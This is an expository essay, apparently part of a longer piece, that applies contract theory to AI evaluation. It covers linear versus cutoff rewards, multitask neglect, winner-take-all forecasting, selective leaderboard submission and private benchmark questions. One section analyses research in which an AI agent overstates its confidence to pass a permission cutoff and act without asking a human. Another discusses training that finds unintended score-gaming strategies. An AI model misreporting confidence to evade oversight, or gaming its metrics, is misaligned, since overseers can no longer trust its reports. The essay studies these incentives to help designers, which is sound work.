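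Suppose the share is one third, and the agent has a known action that would leave it with 400 on average after costs. The agent will choose an unknown action only if that leaves it with at least 400 too. Its pay before costs must then also be at least 400. The principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, so it gets at least 800, whatever the agent does. For a general share α, the guarantee is

(1 − α)/α × the agent's best average payoff from known actions

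A bonus has no such protection. Suppose the known action costs nothing and produces 2,400 half the time and 0 otherwise. An action the principal hasn't thought of also costs nothing, and produces 1,200 with a probability of 51% and 0 otherwise. These are the average payoffs under a one-third share and under a bonus of 800 for producing at least 1,200:

| | Agent, one-third share | Principal, one-third share | Agent, bonus | Principal, bonus |
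|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known action | 400 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Unknown action | 204 | 408 | 408 | 204 |

The agent sticks to the known action under the share but switches to the unknown one under the bonus, which cuts the principal's payoff by three quarters.

Carroll shows that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. He starts with an arbitrary contract and finds the worst average result it allows. He then draws a straight line through that point that never falls below the contract's payments. Under a new contract that follows this line, the agent gets at least as much for every level of output, so its known actions are worth at least as much to it as before. The line also preserves the relation between the principal's and agent's payoffs that produced the original guarantee. The new guarantee is therefore at least as good, and removing any fixed payment can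 only help the principal.

The same reasoning applies to a metric whose score is proportional to the value of the output. If training finds an unexpected strategy that scores at least as well as the intended one, that strategy must be at least as valuable. But such a metric has to measure value, which is difficult. Accuracy, for example, is linear in the number of right answers but leaves out the harm done by wrong ones.

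### What linear pay gives up

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) proved in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that linear contracts also have the best guarantee when the principal knows each action's cost and average output but not how the output varies. They then measured how much a linear contract can lose, compared with the optimal contract, when the principal knows everything.

In their simplest example, the agent can produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3. A contract that pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing otherwise leaves the principal with 5/3. (In this model, an agent that is indifferent between two actions takes the one the principal prefers.) To get the same output with a linear contract, the principal has to give the agent two thirds of it and keeps only 1. When the agent has n actions to choose from, the best contract can be worth up to n times as much to the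 principal as the best linear one.

That loss should matter little for metrics, because it comes from having to pay the agent more, and an evaluator can award two points instead of one without spending any money.

An optimal contract can also pay less for higher output. In another of the researchers' examples, the agent gets about 3.93 for an output of 5, 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. A salesperson on such a contract would have a reason to hide or cancel orders. The contract is optimal only because the principal knows exactly how likely each action is to produce each result, which evaluators almost never know about a model in training.

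Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that a principal in Carroll's model can usually get a better guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts than by committing to a single one. This result depends on counting the random choice as protection against the worst case.

### When a cutoff works better

Cutoffs can be the best way to encourage someone to investigate a question carefully. In *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, Keppo and Li (2025) study a junior analyst who researches a company and then recommends investing in it or passing. More research makes the recommendation more accurate but takes more effort. The firm eventually sees how the investment would have performed, even if it passed.

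In their numerical example, good and bad investments are equally likely, and the return can take three values:

| Return | Probability if bad | Probability if good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% |

Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 10 when the analyst says "invest" and the return is 2, or says "pass" and the return is 0. An analyst who guesses earns 4 on average, and one who is right 90% of the time earns 5.6. A return of 1 is equally likely for good and bad investments, so if the firm also paid 10 for that return, both analysts would earn 2 more on average and the reward for accuracy would stay the same. If the firm paid only for successful investments, the analyst would always say "invest".

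Keppo and Li proved that a single bonus, paid if the recommendation matches a sufficiently extreme result, is optimal when the two kinds of investment are mirror images in this way and a higher return is never weaker evidence of a good investment. Without those conditions, the firm may need a less regular contract, but never one with more than three levels of payment.

This is consistent with the case for linear pay because the settings differ. The analyst makes one recommendation and can't change the return afterwards, and the firm knows how likely each return is. By contrast, a salesperson can see how close the target is, and the agent in Carroll's model may have options that the principal doesn't know about. Cutoffs therefore work best when the agent can't aim for them and the evaluator knows what to infer from the results.

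A metric's cutoff can also be useful if the graded alternative measures the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues' graded reward rose linearly with the share of supported claims, but the value of the answer didn't, so their all-or-nothing reward worked better.

### Goals that a metric leaves out

Rewarding people on a metric that covers only part of their job can make them do the rest worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

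Suppose a development team divides its time between making a model more accurate, which a benchmark measures, and making it admit uncertainty, which no benchmark measures. The value of the model is the number of weeks spent on accuracy multiplied by the number spent on uncertainty, so it is worthless if the team neglects either. The team will work for 10 weeks on a fixed salary and for 12 weeks if it can earn a bonus:

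| Pay | Weeks on accuracy | Weeks on uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus for accuracy | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal bonuses for both | 6 | 6 | 36 |

With a fixed salary, the team has no reason to prefer either task, so it can split its time evenly as the company asks. If the company pays a bonus for accuracy alone, the team gives up pay for every hour it spends on uncertainty. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in this case a fixed wage is the best linear contract, even if accuracy is easy to measure. Equal bonuses for both tasks would be better still, but they require a reasonably good measure of the work on uncertainty.

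The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. If work on one makes the other easier, the researchers' formula gives a stronger incentive for the one that can be measured. Some language model abilities probably help each other in this way. For example, a model with more knowledge may also recognize false premises more easily.

The agent may also be able to raise the measure without doing anything useful. Holmström describes a case in which measured output is real work plus manipulation, but only the real work has value. If the cost of each is half its square, an agent with a bonus rate of α does an amount α of both. The value of the work minus the total cost is then

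α − α²

This is 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 but 0 at a rate of 1, where the loss from manipulation cancels the entire gain from real work. The best incentive is therefore weaker than it would be with a perfect measure.

In one of Holmström's real examples, managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million in profit from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. In another, an investigation of a 2009 school test in Atlanta found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. Strong incentives were probably only part of the cause in both cases, but both show people finding an easier way to produce the number they were judged on.

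The advice to use a fixed wage does not apply to training, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest equivalent is to limit how strongly training pursues the score, by stopping early or by keeping the model close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, which protected the goal of giving informative answers, which their reward left out.

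In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is also best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly use one AI model to solve problems and another to judge how reliable the solutions are.

### Contests that only one forecaster can win

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe, but a forecaster in a contest may care only about coming first. Suppose three people forecast whether an event will happen, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. Two of them say 50% and 90%, and the third believes the chance is 70%.

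Consider a competition in which three forecasters predict one event, the lowest Brier penalty wins the prize, and the first two forecasts are 90% and 50%. If the third forecaster says 70%, it loses to the 90% forecast when the event happens and to the 50% forecast when it doesn't, so it can't win even if 70% is the true probability. By saying 100%, it would win 70% of the time, although its average Brier penalty would rise from 0.21 to 0.30. Lovén and colleagues cite work by Witkowski and colleagues that found this incentive to exaggerate in winner-take-all forecasting competitions.

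Witkowski and colleagues' repair is to award the prize by a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. If each person's score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and there are n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

These are the third forecaster's chances in the example:

| Report | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Overall |
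|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, best score wins | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100%, best score wins | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70%, lottery | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| 100%, lottery | 37.7% | 17.7% | 31.7% |

The forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so its chance of winning the lottery rises linearly with its own score, and honest reporting again maximizes both. When there are many events, the organizers hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains optimal if the events are independent, and the more events there are, the more likely the most accurate forecaster is to win. With few events, the prize depends heavily on luck.

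### Submitting many models and publishing the best

AI leaderboards create a similar incentive to gamble when a company can enter several times and show only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. The paper argues that selective publication makes scores misleadingly high. Only some companies could choose among private results in this way, while others submitted one model and accepted its score.

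Part of the advantage would exist even if all the variants were equally good. If random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 10 identical models will score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20. The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

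New votes on the published model should gradually remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing the variant that best suited the site's voters. That second part may be a real improvement if the voters want what other users want, or a distortion if they favor something superficial, such as a flattering tone.

Private testing also changes which variants are worth making. A company that has to publish every score should care about the average quality of its entries. If it can publish only the best, it benefits from making the entries as different as possible, because it can hide the bad scores and an unusually good one can take first place. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends limiting the number of private variants and banning the withdrawal of scores after submission. The ban would make bad entries count against the company again, without requiring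 a lottery.

### When confidence buys permission

An AI agent might have to state its confidence before it acts and ask a human unless that confidence is above a cutoff. Lovén and colleagues show that the cutoff can remove the incentive to report honestly, even if the stated confidence is also graded with a proper scoring rule.

Their model gives the agent a reward for accurate confidence plus a reward for completing a task it has permission to do. With the Brier score, overstating a true confidence of p to reach a cutoff of r costs (r − p)². The agent gains from doing so when

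value of permission > weight on the Brier score × (r − p)²

Suppose permission is worth 0.01 and the Brier score has a weight of 1. The agent will then exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points:

| True confidence | Report, cutoff 80% | Allowed? | Report, cutoff 90% | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | No | 65% | No |
| 75% | 80% | Yes | 75% | No |
| 85% | 85% | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| 95% | 95% | Yes | 95% | Yes |

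An 80% cutoff in effect lets the agent act whenever it is at least 70% sure. If the designer wants it to act only when it is at least 80% sure, raising the cutoff to 90% gives the right decisions, but the agent still overstates its confidence when it is between 80% and 90% sure.

This repair works only if the designer knows how much permission is worth to the agent and that value is the same for every task. It also fails if permission is worth too much. In the example, if the value is above 0.04, some agents that are less than 80% sure will claim to be 100% sure, and no cutoff can exclude them without excluding everyone. Making the chance of permission rise gradually with stated confidence doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the agent a reason to exaggerate slightly at many levels of confidence.

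The trilemma in the paper's title is that, if some of the most helpful actions fall below the cutoff, an agent can't always choose the most helpful action while also reporting its confidence honestly and acting without asking. This follows almost directly from having a cutoff, which is meant to stop such actions. The paper's calculation of when and how much the agent will exaggerate its confidence is more informative.

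Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations in which they sampled several outputs and selected among them. The results confirmed all five hypotheses, and they repeated the experiment with two more families of open models. This is evidence about what selection favors under such a reward, but it doesn't show that a trained model would keep exaggerating after the reward was gone.

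Expected calibration error can miss overstated confidence because it doesn't penalize an agent for stating its average success rate on every task. An agent that succeeds on 85% of tasks could clear an 80% cutoff even on tasks where it had little chance of success. Small exaggerations are also slow to detect, since halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

### Scoring advice that affects the decision

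Earlier research on decision scoring rules found a related problem with human advisers. Suppose a company asks an adviser to forecast the chance that each of two plans will succeed, chooses the plan with the higher forecast, and then grades that forecast with the Brier score. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. An honest adviser recommends plan A and receives an average penalty of 0.25. The adviser can reduce this to 0.09 by forecasting plan B honestly but claiming that plan A has only a 5% chance, so that the company chooses plan B.

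The adviser has steered the company toward a bad but predictable plan, much as a language model rewarded only for calibration can give an answer it rates as wrong. According to Lovén and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no strictly proper scoring rule solves this problem for an ordinary decision rule that picks one action. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that when reports determine the decision, a score can reliably elicit only the expected value of the recommended action.

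Chen and co-authors found a way to avoid this problem in 2014. The company commits to picking a plan at random, with every plan having some chance of being picked, then divides each score by the probability of the plan it tried. If it had a 5% chance of trying plan A and does try it, it multiplies the score by 20. On average, each forecast then counts as if the company had tried every plan, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the choice.

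This means sometimes following a plan that looks worse, which may be acceptable for website layouts but not for surgery. The rare scores are also very large, so the adviser's total depends more on luck. Lovén and colleagues point out that the repair doesn't work when the agent values permission itself, because the designer can't rescale a reward the agent gets from the task.

One solution they suggest is to have one model choose the action and another, which gets no reward when permission is granted, estimate the chance of success. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but the second model has to know as much about the action as the first. That may be hard to achieve, since Damani and colleagues' separate confidence model did worse on new tasks than their combined one.

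### Private test questions

Many benchmark designers keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether this secrecy brings scores closer to what users experience. Six simulated companies divided their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds. Their decisions came from language models in some runs and from fixed rules in others. Thirteen benchmarks scored the companies' models on mixtures of six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and coding.

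The researchers compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the simulated users whose needs it best matched. In the runs with language models, switching from public to private questions narrowed the gap between the two on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Those three gaps widened in all 10 pairs of runs.

This happened because the private questions in the simulation measured a slightly different mixture of abilities. The clinical reasoning benchmark depended mostly on knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to general reasoning. The companies' models had become stronger at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. A model that scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge would get 0.605 if knowledge counted for 65% of the benchmark and reasoning for 35%. It would get 0.65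 if each counted for half, although it would be no more useful to a doctor.

When the private questions measured the same mixture as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. Each gap widened in 40% to 70% of the runs, about as expected by chance.

The simulation gives little evidence on whether secrecy discourages companies from gaming a test. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and almost none from companies changing what they worked on. The researchers also chose the private mixtures by hand. Adding a test of specialist knowledge at the start stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The hypothesis it supports best is that private questions should test the same abilities, in the same proportions, as the public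 description states, and this is easy to check on a real benchmark.
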